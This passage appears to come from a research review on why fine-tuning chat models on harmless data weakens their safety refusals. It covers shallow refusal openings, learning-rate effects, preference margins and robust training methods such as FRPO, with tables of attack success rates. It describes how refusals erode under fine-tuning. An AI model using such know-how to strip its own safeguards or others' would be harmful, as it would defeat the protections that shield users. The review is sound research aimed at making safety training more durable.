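| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
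| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. Each prompt stayed the same before and after training, so it does not explain the rise.

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among those that weakened most, in both models and with every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety data may have covered these categories less well. Smaller preference margins in these categories could produce the same pattern, but the study did not measure margins.

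### Replications with newer models

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model five times on Alpaca and five times on Dolly, changing only the random seed. In every case, the models fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests after training, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

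The paper calls both models instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to versions that had only initial training on web text. If the experiment used those versions, the models had few refusals to lose, and part of the rise may come from learning to follow instructions for the first time. GPT-4o-mini, which had safety training, became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues think OpenAI adds its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

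A larger study from the same institute found more mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts, using the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table shows harmful responses from the version of each model that did best on its new task.

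| Model | Before | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two highest figures are probably measurement errors. Models trained to answer with a single letter also gave single-letter answers to harmful requests, and the classifier labelled many of these unsafe. Most of the other changes are small, and some are improvements. The results also depended on the test used. After maths training, the Llama 8B model looked safer than before on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another.

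Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but not always. The damage can be much smaller than in 2023, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recently found that it can still be large with sequential training.

Results differ on whether longer training weakens safety further. Qi and colleagues found that extra passes through the data did not necessarily raise harmfulness further. In experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness kept rising or stayed at its raised level. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered, for reasons they could not identify.

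### The first few words of a refusal

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on the 2023 study, developed this explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that changing only the opening can make a model much safer. When they made the version without safety training begin its responses with a refusal phrase, its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

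The model with safety training differed from the one without it mainly in the first few tokens of its response. Once a harmful answer had begun, both models assigned similar probabilities to the tokens that followed.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change how a model begins its responses. Chat models learn to begin helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in a dataset of summaries or database queries have no such introduction. The model gives these unfamiliar openings a low probability, so the gradient is largest at the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disrupt the openings of refusals.

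The timing of the damage supports this. The model's attack success rate started at 1.5%. After ten training steps, it was 13.6% with database queries and 22.1% with summaries. After more than 600 steps, it was 14.9% and 25.5%, so nearly nine-tenths of the rise came in the first ten steps.

Raising the learning rate gradually over those ten steps prevented most of the damage. The final attack success rate was 3.3% instead of 15.4% for database queries and 3.8% instead of 23.4% for summaries, and the model learned both tasks just as well. Large gradients probably explain only part of the damage, because the AdamW optimizer rescales its steps. Without a gradual start, the first steps are full-sized however large the gradient is. The damage may occur because the opening tokens largely determine the direction of those steps.

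Whether more training on satisfied refusals would help depends on the method:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the target response is a refusal from its first word. Extra training can make that opening more probable, but the model gets no practice in recovering from a harmful opening.
- In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it can't receive a penalty for what follows one. Keeping the reward signal on satisfied prompts would not change this.
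- In DPO, the harmful response is part of the training pair, so training can lower the probability of its later tokens too. But one weight applies to the whole pair. With β = 1, lowering the log-probability of the first harmful token by 5 is enough to cut the weight on every later token to 0.007.

Fading could therefore contribute to shallow refusals under DPO, and a loss that faded later might produce deeper ones. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of training suppressed unsafe responses about three times as much as standard DPO in total, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens. The paper measured this immediately after safety training, before any later fine-tuning, and the staging changed other parts of training besides the weight on satisfied pairs.

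Making a model more confident in behaviour it has already learned can also do harm. For example, the more probability a model assigns to opening with "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", the more an answer without that phrase departs from what the model has learned. Continuing to train on helpful examples the model already gets right could therefore make later fine-tuning weaken refusals more.

In the most relevant experiment, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra safety training on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, the model trained on an ordinary refusal, and half the time on a response that began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also included ordinary instructions paired with its own answers. They then fine-tuned the original model and the new one on the same harmless tasks.

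| Later training | Attack success rate, original model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 0.9% |

The two models did about equally well on the new tasks. This is good evidence that safety training can affect how long refusals last even when later data contains no safety examples.

It is harder to tell which part of the extra training helped. The original model had written the refusals itself, so it already got the ordinary ones largely right. The switches from harm to refusal seem the more likely cause, because they taught the model something it could not do. But ten passes over the ordinary refusals might also have strengthened their openings. Training a third model only on the ordinary refusals would separate the two effects.

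### A pull towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) attributes the loss to elasticity, a model's tendency to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the initial training on web text. The paper measures a model's fit to a dataset by how well the model compresses the text, which depends on how much probability it gives that text. When further training disturbs the model, the change in compression varies inversely with the size of the dataset. If this relation were exact and the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would change 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

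In the paper's experiments, elasticity grew stronger with larger models and more pretraining data. The theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and cost prevented systematic testing throughout pretraining and alignment.

A model returning to its pretrained behaviour should refuse less often in general. This fits the sequential study, where the Llama model also refused far fewer harmless prompts after fine-tuning. But Sabbaghi and colleagues found that larger models lost less safety, whereas stronger elasticity would make them lose more. A steady pull towards pretraining also does not explain why safety recovered in later passes in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments.

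On this account, new safety examples should help because they make the safety dataset larger. Repeating examples the model already gets right may not. A loss that doesn't fade once the model gets an example right gives that example more influence, but the theory is stated in terms of dataset size, so it is unclear whether extra influence counts as extra data.

### Sharp directions in the weights

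On the curvature explanation of Springer and colleagues, harmless training gradually bends towards the few directions in the weights that refusals depend on. They identify these directions with the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how strongly each small change in the weights affects the model's output probabilities. For a small change Δ, the damage to a safety behaviour is approximately

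½ ΔᵀFΔ.

A step in a direction where F is large does much more damage than an equally long step elsewhere. An experiment cited as evidence that such directions exist found that removing 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety behaviour, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact.

The timing of the damage is a problem for this explanation. If the damage grew with the fourth power of training time throughout a 600-step run, only about one thirteen-millionth of the total would have occurred by step ten. The law sets only a minimum rate, so a fast start is still possible. But refusals fell sharply in the first ten steps, which suggests that the new task's gradient affected them immediately, whereas the theory assumes that it misses the sensitive directions at first. Curvature may matter more for the slower decline that follows.

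*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that safety training left the model's safety behaviour less sensitive to weight changes than in the baseline model. Harmless fine-tuning then concentrated the sensitivity in late layers, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. These results are compatible with safety behaviour being much more sensitive to some weight changes than to others within one model, but they suggest that much of this sensitivity appears during the later fine-tuning. The paper also found that safety could collapse even when no training examples had gradients that directly opposed it.

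Continued training on refusals the model already gets right may help protect them from later fine-tuning. Suppose the model can only refuse, with probability q, or comply. The curvature of the loss with respect to the log-odds of refusing is q(1 − q), which is 0.0099 when q is 99% and 0.001 when q is 99.9%. The same small fall in log-odds would do about a tenth as much damage at 99.9% as at 99%. The supervised gradient, 1 − q, shrinks at almost the same rate, so an example with little training signal left also lies on a flatter part of the loss.

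But F also depends on how quickly the log-odds change with the weights. If further training raised the log-odds by making refusal rely more on the same few weights, a given change to those weights would lower the log-odds more. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and later fine-tuning may make much larger ones.

### Learning rate and batch size

Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made Llama-2-7B-Chat more harmful when it was trained on Alpaca. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how large such effects can be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, then measured its average score on five other tests, including two on safety. Changes are in percentage points.

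| Training | New task | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, learning rate 0.00005, batches of 128 | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| Supervised, learning rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | +11.95 | −1.22 |

The two supervised runs used the same data and number of passes, but the gentler one did better on the new task and showed no forgetting on average. In other experiments, gentler settings lowered performance on the new task, though often only slightly. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to use software tools, a gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on six general tests.

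Refusals weakened even when Joshi and colleagues chose the settings that best balanced learning and retention for three tasks. The Qwen model's score on a test of refusals fell from 77.2 to 75.1 after science training, to 73.8 after tool-use training and to 65.2 after training for a bar exam. Some of these losses may not be specific to safety. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that require written responses, including refusals, fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on multiple-choice tests fell by 3 to 8.

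Small batches had opposite effects in the two studies, apparently because the learning rates differed. With a fixed number of passes through the data, smaller batches mean more training steps. Qi and colleagues combined small batches with a higher learning rate than recommended. Joshi and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, models trained with batches of 16 generally learned as much as those trained with larger batches, or more, without forgetting more.

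### Fixed answers and the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it has just generated, known as on-policy data. *Retaining by Doing* argues that this is the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on general-knowledge questions, GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its score on them by 14.6 points with no drop on other tests. Supervised training on a larger model's answers raised it by 11.1 points but lowered performance on the other tests by 38.5 points.

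Other differences between the methods mattered less. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO had little effect on forgetting in most settings. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually showed a similarly low level of forgetting.

A simple model with bell-shaped distributions suggests why on-policy data might help. One peak represents old knowledge and another the new task. Imitating fixed answers moved some probability from the old peak to cover the new task, and the old peak lost 12 percentage points of its overlap with the target. On-policy training moved the second peak into place and left the old one largely intact. This result depends on the model starting with two peaks. When it started with only one, on-policy training caused slightly more forgetting than imitation did.

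The model also has to generate new answers as training proceeds. In *Retaining by Doing*, training on correct answers the model had generated before the run still caused severe forgetting, while generating new ones before each pass caused little or none. Fraser and colleagues got a better result with old answers. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions raised harmfulness far less than fine-tuning it on the datasets' original answers. But they kept every answer, right or wrong, so the model had little to learn, and they used a lower learning rate.

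Joshi and colleagues dispute that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting, because the gentler supervised run in the table above retained as much as GRPO. They also compared supervised training with an on-policy method that learns from written examples. After they tuned both methods for learning and retention, the results were similar on science and tool use. On the bar exam, the on-policy method learned more and forgot less, with the refusal score falling to 70.9, compared with 65.2 under supervised training. The on-policy method also worked across a wider range of learning rates. On-policy data therefore seems to help most when the training settings are aggressive or the new task is hard to learn without forgetting.

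### Comparing safety objectives fairly

These effects can easily be larger than any difference between two safety losses. If the model trained with a non-fading loss keeps more refusals but learns less of the new task, its refusals may have lasted only because fine-tuning changed the model less.

SafeLoRA restricts fine-tuning to protect safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that, after training on school maths, the safest SafeLoRA version of Llama 8B gave harmful responses to 2.5% of prompts, compared with 6.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its maths accuracy rose only from 45.9% to 49.7%, about a sixth of the ordinary gain. Another SafeLoRA version allows a fairer comparison because its accuracy reached 67.8%, close to the 68.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. It gave harmful responses to 3.2% of prompts, so it kept most of the safety benefit. On science questions, however, the most accurate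 SafeLoRA version was both less accurate and more harmful than the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

Researchers should also compare how far each model moved from its starting point, for example by measuring the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. They should not match the models' divergence on harmful prompts. Under the assumptions of Springer and colleagues, that divergence equals the loss of safety, so matching it would remove the difference the experiment is meant to find.

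Distance between the old and new weights is a poor predictor of forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of this distance and saw no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that did not. Divergence on the new task is also an imperfect predictor, so the models need to match on new-task performance as well. In practice, this means fine-tuning each model at several learning rates and comparing refusals where new-task scores are equal.

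Each setting also needs repeated runs. In the most variable case Fraser and colleagues reported, the best and worst of five seeds differed by nine points, which implies a standard deviation of about four points. With five runs for each safety loss, a difference of less than about five points between the averages could easily be due to chance.

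## Whether a larger preference margin protects a behaviour

If a safety example kept its full gradient after the model had learned to refuse, its preference margin would keep growing. Later training would then have to lower the margin by more before the model complied. This margin hypothesis is the main reason to expect refusals to last longer under a loss whose gradient doesn't fade.

In the one-variable model the hypothesis holds automatically, because each step of later training lowers every margin by the same amount. In a real model, margins also differ in sensitivity, the most a margin can change per unit of weight movement. The distance the weights can move before a refusal fails depends on its margin divided by its sensitivity. With a margin of 6 and a sensitivity of 2, the nearest point of failure is about 3 units away. If more training raised the margin to 12 and the sensitivity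 to 4, that distance would still be about 3 units, so the refusal would be no safer.

### How margins grow on examples the model gets right

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate perfectly, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. With the logistic loss, which DPO also uses, the boundary keeps turning even after every example is on the right side. It moves very slowly towards the position that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. They suggest that this helps to explain why further training can be useful after the training error reaches zero.

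*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) uses this result to write the weights after t steps as ŵ log t plus a bounded remainder, where ŵ is the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Ignoring the remainder, the examples nearest the boundary have a margin of log t and, under an exponential loss, a gradient weight of 1/t. An example twice as far from the boundary has a margin of 2 log t and a gradient weight of 1/t². After 1,000 steps, its gradient weight is a thousandth of theirs, but its margin is growing twice as fast because the nearest examples increase the weights that all examples share. The refusal of a blatant request could likewise gain margin with almost no gradient of its own, as long as harder requests of a similar kind stayed in the data.

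With a hinge loss, nothing turns the boundary towards the widest gap once every example has reached the threshold.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the boundary reaches the widest gap for many losses whose tails shrink faster than any power of the margin, but not for losses with heavier tails. A heavier tail leaves more weight on easy examples, so they keep influencing the direction of the boundary. They also showed that, for linear models with an exponential loss, larger steps can make up for the vanishing gradients and speed up convergence. A developer might therefore be able to enlarge margins without changing the loss. These theorems cover linear models and linear networks, but not language models.

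### Which examples image classifiers forget

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) studied which training examples image classifiers forget. They counted a forgetting event whenever a network misclassified an example it had previously got right. They checked each example only when it came up in training, so they could have missed some events. Across five runs, the network never forgot 91.7% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 31.3% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

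The later the network learned an example, the more often it tended to forget it (rank correlation 0.56). Behaviours learned early therefore tended to be more stable, at least while their examples stayed in the data.

They also tested the effect of removing examples from the training data. They took 5,000 photographs that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained it on each group in turn for 20 passes. Training on the forgettable photographs did little harm to performance on the others, but training on the never-forgotten ones sharply reduced performance on the forgettable ones. Larger margins might explain the difference, but Toneva and colleagues suggest that the forgettable examples "support" the rest. Both groups contain the same ten classes, so an unusual picture of a truck also teaches the network about ordinary trucks. Training on programming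 exercises does not support refusals in this way.

Maini and colleagues trained a network on half of a dataset until it made no errors, then trained it only on the other half and recorded when it permanently forgot each example from the first. In CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels changed at random, the network learned many mislabelled photographs as quickly as correctly labelled ones, but forgot them much sooner. Forgetting time identified the wrong labels with a score of 0.94 and learning time with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

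Learning an example slowly did not make the network forget it sooner either. In a dataset combining the digits and the photographs, many photographs took as long to learn as the mislabelled examples, but the network remembered them for far longer. Examples from small subgroups were also slow to learn, yet subgroup size had little to do with how soon the network forgot them.

Their theory attributes these results to how strongly an example's features overlap with the later data. A mislabelled truck resembles many correctly labelled trucks, so training on each of them pushes the model away from the wrong label. A rare example has little in common with the later data, so the model's prediction for it drifts mostly at random. If the second stage continued forever, the model would reach a solution that depended only on the second dataset, so a larger margin could delay forgetting but not prevent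 it.

A refusal could resemble either a mislabelled example or a rare one. If a model represents a harmful request mainly as another request, thousands of helpful answers will push the model away from refusing, as correct labels push it away from a wrong one. If it represents harmful requests separately, the refusal will be more like a rare example. The learning rate also matters. Maini and colleagues found that a network could learn the second half of the data at a very low rate without forgetting the first.

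### The sequential DPO study

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured preference margins directly in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then on another, without further training on the first. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with about 1% as many parameters as the model. Each stage went through its data once and used the model from the start of that stage as its reference.

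They repeated this in both orders with four datasets. The objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness for PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, verbosity (how detailed an answer is) and coherence for HelpSteer2, and instruction-following and honesty for UltraFeedback.

The table shows what happened to the first objective on held-out pairs. Bhandari and colleagues measured every margin relative to the original model and multiplied it by β = 0.3. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a larger margin than in the original model, so it starts at 50%.

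| First objective, then second | Margin after first stage | After second | Accuracy after first stage | After second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
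| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instruction-following | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

Large margins look durable here. All three margins above 5 after the first stage kept rising, while three of the four below 1 fell. The weak harmlessness margin from HH-RLHF shrank by nearly a quarter, and the strong one from PKU-SafeRLHF grew by a fifth.

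The verbosity result fits this pattern less well. Its margin was more than four times the weak harmlessness margin, yet its accuracy fell by about as much (6.0 points against 5.6) after a much shorter second stage (about 58 steps against 281). The average verbosity margin hardly moved, so the losses must have been on pairs with margins far below the average. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by 9.9 points, which can happen if large gains on some pairs outweigh small losses on many others.

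The two harmlessness margins also differ by a factor of 15, although both came from DPO with the same settings. DPO's weight on a pair is below one millionth at a margin of 14, so the fading weight evidently did not keep the margin small. The difference probably comes from the data, since many of the harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. Pairs that share this contrast can raise one another's margins even after their own gradients have almost disappeared.

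### Whether the margin did the protecting

Bhandari and colleagues ran both orders, so their results include a control. The table below compares how training on a dataset changed the margin on the other objective when the model had already trained on that objective and when it started from the original model, with a margin of zero.

| Objective measured | Dataset trained on | Change with an existing margin | Change from zero |
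|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | −0.50 | −0.51 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | Coherence | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | Verbosity | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmlessness | Helpfulness | +2.86 | +1.32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | Harmlessness | +0.61 | +0.76 |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | Honesty | +6.92 | +6.15 |
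| UltraFeedback honesty | Instruction-following | +7.78 | +7.47 |

The direction is the same in every row, and most of the amounts are similar, so whether a margin rose or fell depended mainly on how the two datasets were related. Helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF raised harmlessness even in a model with no harmlessness margin, so on average it did not push against the strong harmlessness margin. The survival of that margin therefore does not show that a margin of 14 would withstand training that did push against it.

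One part of the hypothesis has some support. Coherence training lowered the verbosity margin by roughly the same amount whether that margin started at 4 or at zero. If that is typical, a behaviour that starts with a larger margin will still have a larger one after later training. But this is a single comparison between average margins, and the coherence margin, by contrast, fell much more when the model had already trained on coherence.

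Comparing pairs within one dataset removes some of the differences between datasets. Bhandari and colleagues sorted the pairs by their margin after the first stage and divided them into quarters. They measured the margin in the model's own average log-probability per token, without a reference model, so these figures are on a different scale from those above.

In HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the largest margins lost the most after harmlessness training (0.093), while the bottom quarter did not change. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the top quarter of harmlessness pairs gained the most (0.151, against 0.032 for the bottom quarter), and in UltraFeedback the top quarters gained 0.805 and 1.027. A second stage that scaled all margins up or down in proportion would produce both patterns, because the largest margins would change most.

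High-margin pairs also have more room to fall. A drop from 1.0 to 0.9 is larger than a drop from 0.02 to −0.02, but only the second reverses the preference. The average change in each quarter doesn't show how many pairs crossed zero, which matters more for whether a large margin protects a preference. The harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF most resemble a refusal under pressure. Their two lower quarters lost about 0.025 each, the third gained 0.005 and the top one lost 0.009, which mildly favours the margin hypothesis.

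Direct conflict between the objectives doesn't seem to explain the losses. Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the two objectives' gradients, which is −1 when they point in opposite directions and 0 when they are perpendicular. The averages ranged from −0.007 to 0.028. If the gradients were equally long, 281 steps at a cosine of −0.007 would undo about as much as two steps taken directly against the first objective. However, they measured the gradients only for the LoRA parameters, on one fixed batch, five to eight times per run. Averaging over a batch can also hide conflict, because harm to some pairs cancels benefits to others.

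### From stored pairs to generated refusals

All these margins compare two stored responses. Bhandari and colleagues did not have the models generate answers, so a fall from 0.925 to 0.707 may or may not correspond to fewer refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* comes closest to testing, with generated answers, whether extra training on refusals protects them. It took two chat models that already refused more than 90% of a set of harmful requests and gave copies of them further safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples. The copies then refused every request in the set.

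Each model then trained for five epochs on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly. The table shows attack success rates after this training, averaged over two runs.

| Model and harmless data | No extra safety training | 256 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
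| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca with LoRA | 2.4% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca with LoRA | 4.5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

The smaller amount of safety training was followed by more harm in five of the six rows. The larger amount helped in four, but only one of those gains exceeded six points. A perfect refusal score before fine-tuning did not guarantee that the model would keep refusing afterwards.

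This is an imperfect test of the margin hypothesis. GPT-4o wrote the refusals in the 10,000 examples, so the models may have been learning new wording as well as practising a behaviour they already had. The harmless training was also severe when it changed all the weights. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after only 100 examples. Larger margins might matter more under gentler training, although the LoRA results for Llama offer little support for this.

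The paper measured a margin on the first word of the response for the Llama model with 10,000 extra examples. This margin was the highest score among words that begin a refusal minus the highest score among words that begin compliance. It was positive before the Alpaca training and negative after it. The refusal score still rose through the model's later layers, but the compliance score rose further. The margin therefore fell largely because compliance got stronger, and the model could still produce a refusal.

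The larger set of extra examples did have a lasting effect beyond the opening words. When the researchers started each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on the larger set, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one trained on 256 extra examples. Both drops fit the evidence that fine-tuning mainly disrupts how a response begins.

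The paper found that sensitivity to weight changes was about a hundred times lower after safety training. This may be another sign of attenuation, because the measure squares the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, and that gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

### When more training makes a model easier to damage

More safety training can also leave a model more fragile. *Language Models Resist Alignment* trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe responses, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer before the unsafe training, but their safety scores then fell faster and ended lower, which the paper describes as a rebound effect.

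Ending lower after starting higher contradicts the margin hypothesis, though a faster fall alone would be unsurprising. The supervised loss explains part of the drop. Its gradient is largest on tokens to which the model gives a low probability, so data that contradicts a refusal initially pushes harder against a firmer one. *Language Models Resist Alignment* attributes the rebound to a pull back towards pretraining, and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that examples with large gradients trigger it more than others. Harmless exercises do not contradict refusals, so the rebound may be weaker or absent for the customer who trains only on code.

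Pretraining provides a different kind of evidence. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "catastrophic overtraining" for cases in which longer pretraining leaves a model worse after later changes. They compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before instruction tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After instruction tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on several other tests.

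To find out why, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of the same size to their weights. The noise did more damage to the models with longer pretraining, as did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Longer pretraining improved performance but also made the models more sensitive to changes in their weights, and beyond a certain point the added sensitivity outweighed the improvement. The researchers did not see overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

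*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) traces the problem to developers lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. In simpler networks, training tends to keep the sharpest curvature of the loss (its sharpness) near a limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so cutting the rate tenfold raises that limit tenfold. In two language models trained for a long period at a constant rate, estimated sharpness stayed flat during that period and rose steeply once the rate fell. In one of them, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

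Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and most of their models had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. The length of training may also matter. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run of their small models, but the models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. A longer schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the explanations based on training length and learning rate are compatible.

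Training towards flat regions of the loss seems to help. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that an optimizer that favours such regions delayed overtraining in 60-million-parameter models. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also gave a better balance between learning a new task and forgetting old ones, even when they made the original model slightly worse.

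These overtraining studies show that a model can get better at something while becoming easier to damage. They varied pretraining and measured general language ability, so they didn't test safety training or refusals. A long safety stage that ended at a very low learning rate might similarly increase both the margin of refusals and their sensitivity.

Researchers could test whether a larger margin protects refusals by saving copies of a model at several points in one safety training run, all after it already refuses every test request. The copies would share the same data and loss, and differ only in the amount of further training. Adding equal noise to each copy's weights would quickly measure how sensitive its refusals are. But random noise may miss the few directions that refusals depend on, so researchers would also need to fine-tune each copy on the same harmless data and count how many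 test requests it still refuses.

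## Whether concentrating on the worst responses makes safety last

A developer could also train for durability directly. Sabbaghi and colleagues designed Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO) for this by modifying GRPO so that a model's worst responses count for more. Like GRPO, FRPO has no reward signal on a prompt when every sampled response succeeds equally. Yet refusals trained with FRPO survived later fine-tuning better than refusals trained with GRPO. This result is the main evidence against the worry that refusals erode simply because training stopped rewarding them.

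### From the worst nearby model to a weighting

GRPO maximises the average reward of the model in training. FRPO maximises the average reward of the worst model that later fine-tuning might turn it into. If π is the model in training and Q is a later version of it, FRPO chooses π to maximise

(lowest average reward of any Q within reach) − β · KL(π ‖ reference).

A version Q is within reach if KL(Q ‖ π), averaged over prompts, is at most ρ. Because the limit applies to an average, Q can differ a lot from π on some prompts if it stays close to π on the others.

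The derivation goes as follows:

1. Hold π fixed and look for the worst Q. A Lagrange multiplier λ puts a price on divergence, so the worst Q is the one that minimises average reward + λ · (KL(Q ‖ π) − ρ).
2. The solution multiplies the probability of each response y by e^(−r(y)/λ), where r is its reward, and divides by a normalising constant Z. This constant is the average of e^(−r/λ) over π's own responses to the prompt.
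3. Putting this Q back into the formula gives −λ ln Z − λρ, averaged over prompts.
4. In principle ρ determines the best λ. Sabbaghi and colleagues choose λ themselves, so λρ becomes a constant and drops out. Training then maximises −λ ln Z, minus the KL penalty.

The quantity −λ ln Z is called the entropic risk. For large λ it is close to the mean reward minus the variance divided by 2λ, and as λ goes to infinity FRPO becomes GRPO. A small λ penalises even rare bad responses heavily. In the table, a refusal earns 1, a harmful answer earns 0, and λ is 0.2.

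| Share of harmful answers | Average reward | FRPO's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| None | 1 | 1 |

Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.009 to the average reward but 0.15 to FRPO's objective, because small changes can make a rare response common. For the model that fails 1% of the time, the worst Q in step 2 gives harmful answers 60% of the time.

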